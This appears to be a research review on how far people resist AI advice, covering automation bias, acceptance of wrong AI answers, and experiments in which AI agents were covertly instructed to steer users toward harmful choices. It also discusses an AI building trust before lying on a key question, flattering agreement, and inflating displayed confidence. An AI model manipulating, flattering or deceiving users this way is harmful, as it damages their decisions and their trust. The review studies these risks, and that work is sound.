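This may not mean that people discounted the AI's advice. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisers' £35.90, so even participants who trusted the AI more had little reason to donate a different amount. The AI also adapted to the people it advised. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how much to give, it chose the full £97 in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it explicitly or implicitly endorsed what the participant was doing 87% of the time,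 compared with 47% for human advisers. The weight of advice can't show much influence when the adviser recommends roughly what the judge already planned.

The sample was also too small to rule out modest effects. The AI group's figure was £4.60 lower than the no-advice group's, with a 95% confidence interval from about £10 lower to £1 higher. Maier and colleagues describe the evidence for no difference as weak to moderate.

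Another of their results bears on the idea that people are vigilant. The more participants thought their adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative they found it, whether the adviser was an AI or a person. If agreement makes an adviser seem honest, people will be least suspicious of an AI that flatters them, even though flattery can be a way to manipulate them.

Other comparisons that Maier and colleagues cite have mixed results. In one, advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, and it made no difference whether a person or an AI wrote it. In another, which used economic games, people preferred human advice, which made them more generous than AI advice did.

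In a pension experiment with 400 participants, even a specific recommendation had little effect. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports how far participants' portfolios were from an AI's recommendation before and after they saw it. The later distance depended mostly on the earlier one, with a coefficient of 0.925. If everyone moved the same fraction of the way toward the recommendation, the coefficient would be 1 minus that fraction, which implies a weight of about 0.08. Given the standard error, the weight could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.16. This estimate is approximate, because the regression includes other variables and people's choices vary a little even without advice, but it is far below any weight in the table.

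### Acting on personal advice

People seem much more willing to follow chatbots' advice in studies that ask them afterward what they did. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on topics such as health, careers and relationships. But Luettgau and colleagues found that the advice did not improve people's lives.

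This doesn't necessarily contradict the meta-analyses, which suggest that people resist AI when a task calls for personal treatment. Those studies compared AI with humans, and someone might prefer a friend's advice about a relationship but still follow a chatbot's when no friend is available.

People can also follow advice without being influenced by it. Someone who has already decided to look for a new job, and whose chatbot approves, can truthfully report following its advice. In the judge-advisor system, her weight of advice would be undefined because the advice is the same as her first answer. Chatbots agree with their users so often that such reports probably overstate how much chatbots change people's decisions. A better measure would record people's intentions before the conversation and check what they did afterward without relying on self-reports.

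Advice that agrees with people can still affect them. *Tailored to you* cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering AI advice made people less inclined to be helpful or considerate toward others. It also cites a study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which repeated exposure to such advice affected people's satisfaction with their social lives.

### Can the human discount be applied to AI?

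For factual estimates, people probably give AI advice more weight than human advice. By the averages in the table, advice that is 100 units from a judge's own estimate moves her about 45 units if she thinks it came from a machine and 30 if she thinks it came from a person. If the advice is wrong, it does about 50% more damage when she thinks it came from a machine. Users would therefore resist a misaligned AI less than the studies of human advice suggest, at least until they saw it make mistakes.

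People also discount better AI more, which makes the discount less useful as protection. The Osaka students gave a mediocre adviser all the weight it deserved, while people who knew that an algorithm had drawn on 314 estimates gave it about a third of the weight it deserved. The weights in these two experiments differed much less than the value of the advice. People do respond to evidence of quality, as the jar experiment shows, but too weakly to give excellent machines the weight they deserve.

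Most of the table shows how people react to the way advice is labelled. Only the Osaka experiments used a language model's own answers, and even there the advice was a single number with no explanation or conversation. A chatbot can answer objections, and its users often ask before they have formed an opinion, both of which could raise the weight they give its advice well above 0.45. But a pension saver who already has a portfolio in mind may hardly change it. Using a weight from experiments on photographs and jars to predict how someone will make a personal decision would be little better than guessing.

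## How often do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

People who consult an AI follow most of the wrong answers it gives them. On one set of reasoning puzzles, they followed about 80% of them. In conversations about science questions, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded most people who were unsure to accept its next answer.

The wrong answers in these studies were either the AI systems' own mistakes or errors planted by researchers. None came from an AI pursuing its own goals. But the user sees a confident, false answer whatever the cause, so the studies give some idea of how much people would resist a misaligned AI that simply stated a wrong answer.

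### False alarms and missed warnings

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The bias can lead to errors of commission, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a warning system reports a fire, even though the other instruments look normal. It can also lead to errors of omission, such as overlooking a real fire because no warning came.

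Discounting advice can only help with errors of commission, because a judge can't discount advice she never receives. If she asks a chatbot to check a contract and it fails to mention a harmful clause, she has no estimate to move toward or away from. Distrust would still help if it made her read the contract herself, but the weight of advice doesn't measure that. The experiments below concern errors of commission, so they don't cover any harm an AI does by omitting information.

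### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave people seven puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

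In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot GPT-4o as often as they liked. Shaw and Nave secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and a tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. Those with access consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

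The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence. It leaves out the puzzles on which people didn't ask the chatbot. People followed it on about 42% of all the puzzles it would have gotten wrong. Many people would also have given the same wrong answer on their own. The loss of accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles, while people with access to the chatbot solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot when it was wrong therefore lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, or nearly a third.

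Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for participants without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were more selective and not just more skeptical.

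But payment and feedback also made people better at solving puzzles alone, which changes the comparison:

| | Puzzle without AI | AI gives a wrong answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42% correct | 31% correct | 12 points |
| Payment and feedback | 64% correct | 46% correct | 19 points |

When the chatbot was wrong, motivated participants did better than unmotivated ones, but still much worse than they did working alone. There is no sign that this loss was smaller for motivated participants. It appeared larger, but that may be due to chance, because the figures for working alone come from only one puzzle per person.

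### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Everyone in those experiments had to give an answer. Outside the laboratory, people can also decide they don't know enough to answer, which protects them from acting on a bad guess. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice weakens this protection.

In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Text on the internet seldom mentions such details, and the language model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

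In Experiment 1a, participants could send each question to the live model, which failed to reply about 10% of the time. To rule out any effect of these failures, Marcoccia and colleagues used saved wrong answers from the model in all the later experiments. In Experiments 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. These participants saw a reminder of the payments before every question in Experiments 3 and 4. In Experiment 4, the AI's answer also appeared automatically, instead of people choosing whether to see it.

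| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment. The groups with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct. In Experiment 3, when there was no payment, people without AI were right on about 41% of the questions they chose to answer, and people with AI were right on 11%. Only Experiment 2 measured confidence. When there was no payment, it was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

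Payment made people somewhat more careful. They asked for the AI's advice less often (about 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Experiment 3), and their accuracy with AI rose by 5 to 7 percentage points in each experiment. Those with access to AI also declined about 6 percentage points more often in Experiments 3 and 4, but not in Experiment 2, which mentioned the payment only at the start. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no evidence of this. They compare their results with 2000 research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people made fewer errors of commission when they were accountable for their accuracy.

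Even so, following the AI cost people money. Based on the percentages for Experiment 3, the average paid participant lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it. Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that and may have reasonably expected a good answer. Most people have probably found chatbots fairly reliable on films, and the newer models the researchers tried were often right on every question except the hardest one. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether people would decline as rarely if the AI were usually right. Even if users' trust is reasonable, they are just as exposed when the AI is wrong.

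### Advisers that keep being wrong

If people trust a bad AI only because they have no experience with it, a few errors should reduce their trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

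The researchers told the adviser, a language model, to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false claims if necessary. Participants knew only that it might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

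The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. In Experiments 1 and 2, this conversation was about a question they felt unsure of, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. In Experiment 3, it was about the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong.

| Participants | Adviser always right before | Adviser right half the time | Adviser always wrong before |
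|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback (Experiment 1) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback (Experiment 2) | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback (Experiment 3) | 67% | | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback (Experiment 3) | 38% | | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. People sometimes resisted a false claim in an early conversation, but this didn't make them more skeptical of the adviser later. With feedback, they did learn, but unsure participants still followed the adviser 61% of the time after seeing it fail four times in a row, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Jones and colleagues estimate that only about 40% would have switched by chance.

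Trust started high and fell only when people saw errors. In Experiment 4, where everyone got feedback, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and the researchers didn't tell people which. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, people switched to the AI's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time, although both kinds of adviser were usually right in these cases.

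Much of the AI's influence came from conversation. In Experiment 3, participants who had a conversation with the AI gave up their confident, correct answers 42% of the time, compared with 17% for those who saw only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer. Experiments that give advice as a bare number may therefore understate how much a chatbot can sway people.

Participants also had trouble working out why an adviser was wrong. Those with the worst adviser in Experiment 1 thought honest mistakes (rated 5.7 out of 7) and instructions to mislead them (5.9) were almost equally likely explanations. A user who can't tell the difference may treat signs of misalignment as ordinary errors and keep asking the same AI for advice.

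The experimental conditions probably favored the AI. Nobody earned money for accuracy, the first three experiments used undergraduates, and few people care deeply about physics puzzles. Jones and colleagues note that the shifts were several times larger than in most comparable research on AI persuasion.

### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

Wrong AI advice affects doctors too, even though they have more knowledge and stronger reasons to be careful. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations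 for three of the cases.

About 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points for reasoning and 18 for choosing the right diagnosis. If these averages cover all six cases and the errors affected only the three with flawed recommendations, the average loss on those three was about twice as large.

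The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it compares bad advice with good advice but not with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. The review adds that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check.

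*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much experience helps. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
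|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. As in the Pakistani trial, the comparison is with good advice, so part of the difference arises because the right suggestions helped.

### Does it help to answer first?

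Judges in the judge-advisor system always have a first estimate to favor, but many of Marcoccia and colleagues' participants had none. Without AI, people declined to answer about a third of the questions in most of the experiments, so on those questions they probably had no answer of their own to weigh against the AI's. Marcoccia and colleagues present their result as the opposite of egocentric discounting, but it may instead show how people treat advice when they have no prior opinion.

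If so, people who form an opinion first should resist bad advice better. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared people who answered before seeing advice with people who saw the advice first, in five studies that were not about AI advice. Participants who answered first were more accurate and less influenced by bad advice, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*. Both groups did better than people who received no advice.

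However, participants who saw the advice first adjusted away from it, and their final estimates were close to it less often than those of participants who had answered first. Anchoring could explain both this and the greater influence that bad advice had on them. Suppose an adviser says the Suez Canal opened in 1830, when it actually opened in 1869. A judge who sees this advice first may decide that 1830 sounds too early and say 1845. She has rejected the advice but still started from it, and she is 24 years off. A judge who first guessed 1905 and moves about a quarter of the way toward 1830 says 1886 and is 17 years off. Adjusting away from good advice also makes the estimate less accurate.

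*First Impressions* (2026) found that order also matters for AI advice. People read ordinary users' reviews and an AI summary. The summary influenced them most when it came first, especially if it was negative. When it came after the reviews, it often didn't change their opinion at all. These readers resisted the AI because of what other people had told them, so an opinion can protect someone even if she didn't work it out alone.

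Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, showed radiologists an AI's findings either at the start of a case or after they had made a provisional decision. Those who decided first took no longer, but they rated the AI's advice as less useful. This could mean they were less open to correct advice as well as to wrong advice.

Answering before hearing the advice also isn't enough to protect people. All of Jones and colleagues' participants answered every question before they spoke to the adviser. Those who were only about 20% confident switched nearly 90% of the time without feedback, and those who were 95% confident and correct still switched more than a third of the time. An opinion seems to protect people mainly if they are sure of it, so a quick guess typed before asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject probably gives little protection.

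### Too much reliance and too little

The same person can frequently discount good advice and also frequently follow bad advice, because these are different errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a user follows it 70% of the time without being able to tell when it is wrong. She rejects 24 correct answers and accepts 14 wrong ones. If she follows it only 40% of the time, she accepts 8 wrong answers but rejects 48 correct ones. More discounting reduces one error but increases the other, and to reduce both she has to get better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

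Within a group, some people can be prone to following wrong advice while others miss out on correct advice. Shaw and Nave compared participants who used the chatbot at least twice with those who used it once or never. Without payment or feedback, the frequent users solved 77% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 27% when it was wrong. The others solved 48% and 42%, respectively. They largely avoided the chatbot's errors but missed many correct answers they could have got by asking.

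The physicians in the Pakistani trial accepted too many errors, but US physicians doing the same kind of task got little of the benefit available from a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomized trial of 50 physicians, access to a model did not significantly improve diagnosis. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports scores of 76% with the model and 74% with conventional resources alone, while the model by itself scored 16 points above the conventional group. Distrust may not be the only reason for the physicians' small gain, since doctors who are new to language models may not know how to ask them good questions.

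The same person can also make both errors, depending on how sure she is. Jones and colleagues combined their experiments to estimate how often people with a given level of confidence would switch when an AI disagreed with them:

| Confidence in first answer | Correct person switches to a wrong answer | Wrong person switches to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% |

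At 50% confidence, people followed the AI equally often whether it was right or wrong. At 90%, they were better at telling the difference, but they still gave up most of their correct answers and kept nearly a quarter of their wrong ones. Their confidence was also not a good guide to when to resist, since 45% of the answers they had given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

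## Does discounting hold against an AI that tries to mislead?

People's resistance to advice often fails against an AI with a hidden goal. In one experiment, people moved to a harmful option in about 60% of financial choices after talking to such an AI, twice the rate for people who talked to a neutral one. The AI needed no special psychological tactics, and most people found it helpful. But the influence varies a lot by topic, and much of it fades within months. Changes in stated opinion also don't reliably predict what people will do.

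### An assistant with a hidden motive

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people talk through three hypothetical decisions with an AI agent. Some people faced financial decisions, such as which product to buy, and others faced emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, for example an excessive purchase or a response based on self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after the conversation, so they already had an opinion when the advice came, like the judges in a judge-advisor system.

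Of the three agents, the neutral one tried to help the user, and the manipulative one had instructions to steer the user covertly toward a harmful option. The third had the same hidden aim, plus a list of established psychological strategies such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden motive | Hidden motive and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
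| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden motive raised the rate of harmful changes by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of decision. These differences are between 0.64 and 0.68 on Cohen's h, a scale for comparing two percentages on which 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for two of the financial figures, but the effect sizes match the figures in the table.) The neutral agent moved people to the best option in about 30% of cases, an improvement that anyone who ignored all three agents would have missed.

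The psychological strategies had no detectable effect on people's choices. They made the agent's influence on people's ratings somewhat stronger in the financial decisions but weaker in the emotional ones. They also made the agent's hidden motive easier to notice. In the financial decisions, 29% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the agent with strategies, compared with 13% for the agent that had only a hidden motive. Even so, 79% of them called the agent with strategies helpful. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask directly about hidden motives, so more people may have been suspicious than said so.

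### Larger tests, including a developer's own

In a much larger set of experiments, Google DeepMind (2026) instructed its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, to manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two invented health supplements. After giving a first opinion, they either chatted with Gemini or read cards with one-sided arguments.

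Gemini always had a covert goal, such as promoting the risky fund. In one condition, it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, it was instructed not to deceive the participant or invent facts. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how many of the people whose first opinion went against the goal changed sides. It also shows how many of all participants then donated some of their bonus to a campaign group, invested some in their chosen portfolio or spent some on a trial of a supplement.

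| Outcome | One-sided cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides: finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides: public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides: health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money: finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money: public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money: health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The cards were also meant to persuade people, so the table shows the AI's effect beyond that of one-sided text, not its full effect. This extra effect was large in finance and small in health, where the AI with a covert goal did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it less engaging, and that the health cards, which looked like customer reviews, were unusually convincing.

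Manipulative tactics again made little difference. In the policy conversations, Gemini used them in 30% of its replies when instructed to and in 9% when not, but it changed about as many minds either way. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs, possibly because such appeals annoy people or because Gemini tried them more often on people who were already resisting.

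*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in everyday advice. The researchers had 1,035 people ask a chatbot about problems such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden incentive, such as making users dependent on it or selling them something. The researchers ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation on the conversations, and the results did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. A user who watches for guilt trips and false urgency could therefore miss most of the influence, and a calm recommendation of the wrong fund may do as much damage as pressure.

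### How persuasive is AI?

Research on open persuasion gives a better idea of how much a capable AI can influence people. Until recently, it suggested that AI was about as persuasive as a person. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (g = 0.02, where g is the difference in standard deviations). But the individual results varied widely. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single message instead of a conversation, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025.

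Newer models are more persuasive in conversation than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, then had an AI or a person try to persuade them by text. The AI raised agreement by about 14 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8 points, although they had helped choose the topics, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. After eight hours of coaching with the same AI, they raised it by about 10 points.

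People still seem to discount heavily in these conversations, judging by a rough conversion. Somebody who starts at 50 is 50 points from full agreement, so a shift of 14 points is like a weight of advice of 0.28, about the weight that Yaniv's students gave one another's dates. The comparison is loose, because political opinions are probably harder to change than guesses about history, and because the AI did not name a number. But some people changed their views much more than the average. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

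The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. This fading matters less if the person has already acted. A voter who changes their mind the day before an election, or a saver who moves a pension, may be unable to undo the decision when the effect wears off.

### Opinions and decisions

Experiments on persuasion mostly measure what people say they believe, which is a weak guide to what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to get 14,779 UK adults to support real petitions and sign them with their names and email addresses. A conversation raised the signing rate by 13 percentage points in the first experiment and 20 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed the most opinions were not the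 ones that got the most signatures. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05.

Giving people facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign the petition. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but it increased signing mainly among people who did. These supporters had little reason to discount the AI because it was urging them to act on an opinion they already held. Underweighting advice protects people only when an AI has to change their minds, which isn't always necessary to get them to do something harmful.

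Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern for donations in another of the 2026 experiments. After talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

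People may also accept bad advice more easily when it suits them. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result, and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Advice to lie made reports less honest, while advice to be honest had no effect. Knowing that an AI had written the advice made no difference, so labeling advice as AI-written may not protect people much. Leib and colleagues note that advice can serve as an excuse for something a person is already tempted to do.

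All these decisions were small, and the researchers paid people to take part. People may be more careful when their pension is at stake. The savers who barely changed their portfolios after an AI's recommendation seem to have been more careful, but that AI made its recommendation openly and was not trying to mislead anyone.

### Ways around the discount

An adviser can cancel a known discount by exaggerating, but an AI can also mislead in ways that don't depend on a number. Researchers have tested some of these directly, but there is only indirect evidence for others.

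A judge who sees only an estimate has no reasons to weigh against her own, but a chatbot can give her dozens. The largest study of this, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered 76,977 participants and 19 models. It found that conversations moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. Strategies that produced more checkable claims were also more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

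The 2026 experiments with debaters point to the same conclusion. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied (r = 0.05). If people can't tell which claims are false, they can't discount them more than true ones.

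**Repeated advice may add up (mostly conjecture).** The weight of advice measures the effect of one round of advice, but a chatbot can return to a subject many times. Suppose a judge hears the same recommendation five times, and each time moves 30% of the way from her current opinion toward it. She ends up 83% of the way there, because the remaining distance is 0.7⁵, or 17% of the original. No experiment here tests whether people behave like this. They may realize that repeated advice contains nothing new, and the influence of each round may fade before the next.

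The nearest evidence comes from single sessions. Commitment escalation, one of the eight petition strategies, worked up from small commitments to larger ones. It raised signing by 21 percentage points, but all eight strategies raised it by 16 to 24 points, so escalation did not stand out. In the emotional decisions that Sabour and colleagues studied, people became somewhat more likely to make harmful changes over the three scenarios, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.06).

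**Agreement (tested in part).** Agreement makes people more confident, and Google DeepMind's studies show that it can also push them further in a direction they already favor. Among participants who leaned toward the fund Gemini was promoting, or had no preference, 49% moved at least half of their money from elsewhere into it after talking to the version told to manipulate, compared with 17% after reading the cards. For example, someone with 60% of their money in a risky fund might increase that to at least 80%. These experiments did not test whether an AI could make people overconfident in a mistake by agreeing with them over weeks.

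**An AI might earn trust on easy questions and then mislead people on a crucial one.** Jones and colleagues tested something close to this over a few minutes. After an adviser had been right four times, participants who had received feedback were much more likely to give up a confident, correct answer than those who had not. Feedback exposes a consistently bad adviser, but it also helps one that is honest until the important question. The idea that an AI could keep up such a plan for months and choose the right moment to lie is still a conjecture, about human trust as well as about AI.

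**Influence without a recommendation (tested briefly).** A chatbot can also affect a decision through the considerations it brings up. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 people to write advice for strangers with real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend anything or promote any values. Others read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. The people who talked to a chatbot gave personal interests, such as achievement, more weight relative to social ones than the readers did (d = 0.37 to 0.51).

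The chatbots in these conversations made no recommendation that people could discount. But the shift had almost disappeared by the next task, and the researchers didn't show that it changed anyone's decision. The chatbots also had no hidden aim. An AI that deliberately chose which considerations to raise might have a larger effect, although we can't tell from this study how much larger.

### An AI that learns the discount

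*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) showed that software can learn from data how people respond to advice and adjust its own advice accordingly, in this case to help them. Participants answered two-choice questions, such as which period a painting came from, by moving a marker along a scale to show how sure they were. They then saw advice on the same scale, which was presented as an AI's but was really the average of earlier participants' answers, and could move their marker. Although the advice was right about 80% of the time, and participants knew this, they left their answers unchanged about half the time.

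Vodrahalli and colleagues used these responses, from 246 people, to train a model of human behavior. One part predicted whether someone would change their answer at all, and the other predicted how far they would move. The researchers then searched for the way of presenting the AI's confidence that would make the simulated people most accurate. They used the formula

shown confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α × A + β))

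Here A is the AI's real confidence in its answer, converted to log-odds, a scale on which 50% is 0. The number α controls how steeply the displayed confidence rises with A, and a positive β raises it at every value of A. With α = 1 and β = 0, the AI shows its real confidence. If β is raised to 1, for example, an AI that is 60% sure claims to be 80% sure, and it never claims less than 73%. The best values in the simulation made the AI overconfident.

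The exaggeration worked on new participants. In the UK, people who saw the inflated confidence ended up 5 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the real figures. In the US, accuracy and confidence also rose on nearly all four tasks. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the AI can mislead users this way, and say the method isn't suitable for practical use.

The procedure would work the same way with another goal. If a developer replaced accuracy with sales, the search would find the level of confidence that sells the most. This version is untested, but the 2025 persuasion experiments did something similar. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot then generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion the most.

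Training models on how people respond added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of openly available models, and made a small one as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Across the experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Nobody had asked the models for falsehoods, so training an AI on how people respond can make it misleading even if its developer never intended that.

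Such learning has limits. A user who repeatedly saw confident answers turn out wrong might start to discount them more, and the AI would then have to learn the new discount. Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't study how people would adapt to the AI over time, and their participants received no feedback on whether it was right. Language models are also only moderately good at predicting how much a conversation will change somebody's belief. In Shen and colleagues' tests, predicted and actual changes had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5.

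### Does fluent AI get past people's vigilance?

Most participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment saw nothing wrong with an agent that was working against them. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* offers a possible explanation. People judge a speaker partly by signs that are hard to fake. A person who talks fluently about tax law has probably studied it, and one who listens patiently probably cares. A chatbot is fluent and patient on every subject with almost no effort, and has no visible interest in the outcome. The paper calls these traits "honest non-signals" because they are real but don't carry the information they would in a person.

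According to this hypothesis, people stay vigilant by looking for reasons to doubt, and a chatbot gives them too few. The paper offers an argument rather than experimental evidence, and it covers AI that is meant to be useful, not deliberate manipulation. If the argument is right, though, a misaligned AI would benefit from the same effect. The hypothesis also predicts that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others, which is surprising but testable. The 2026 debating experiments don't support this prediction. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), though knowing about an issue isn't the same as being a sophisticated thinker.

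In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested how people respond to AI advice on everyday moral dilemmas, which set a person's own interests against someone else's. In the first study, participants considered human advisers more trustworthy than AI, but advice was equally persuasive whether it was labelled as human or AI. In the second, participants first used a real chatbot that gave either sensible advice or inappropriate and rambling advice. Its later advice was equally persuasive either way. In the third, the chatbot gave good reasons for its recommendation, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than no reasons did, but absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

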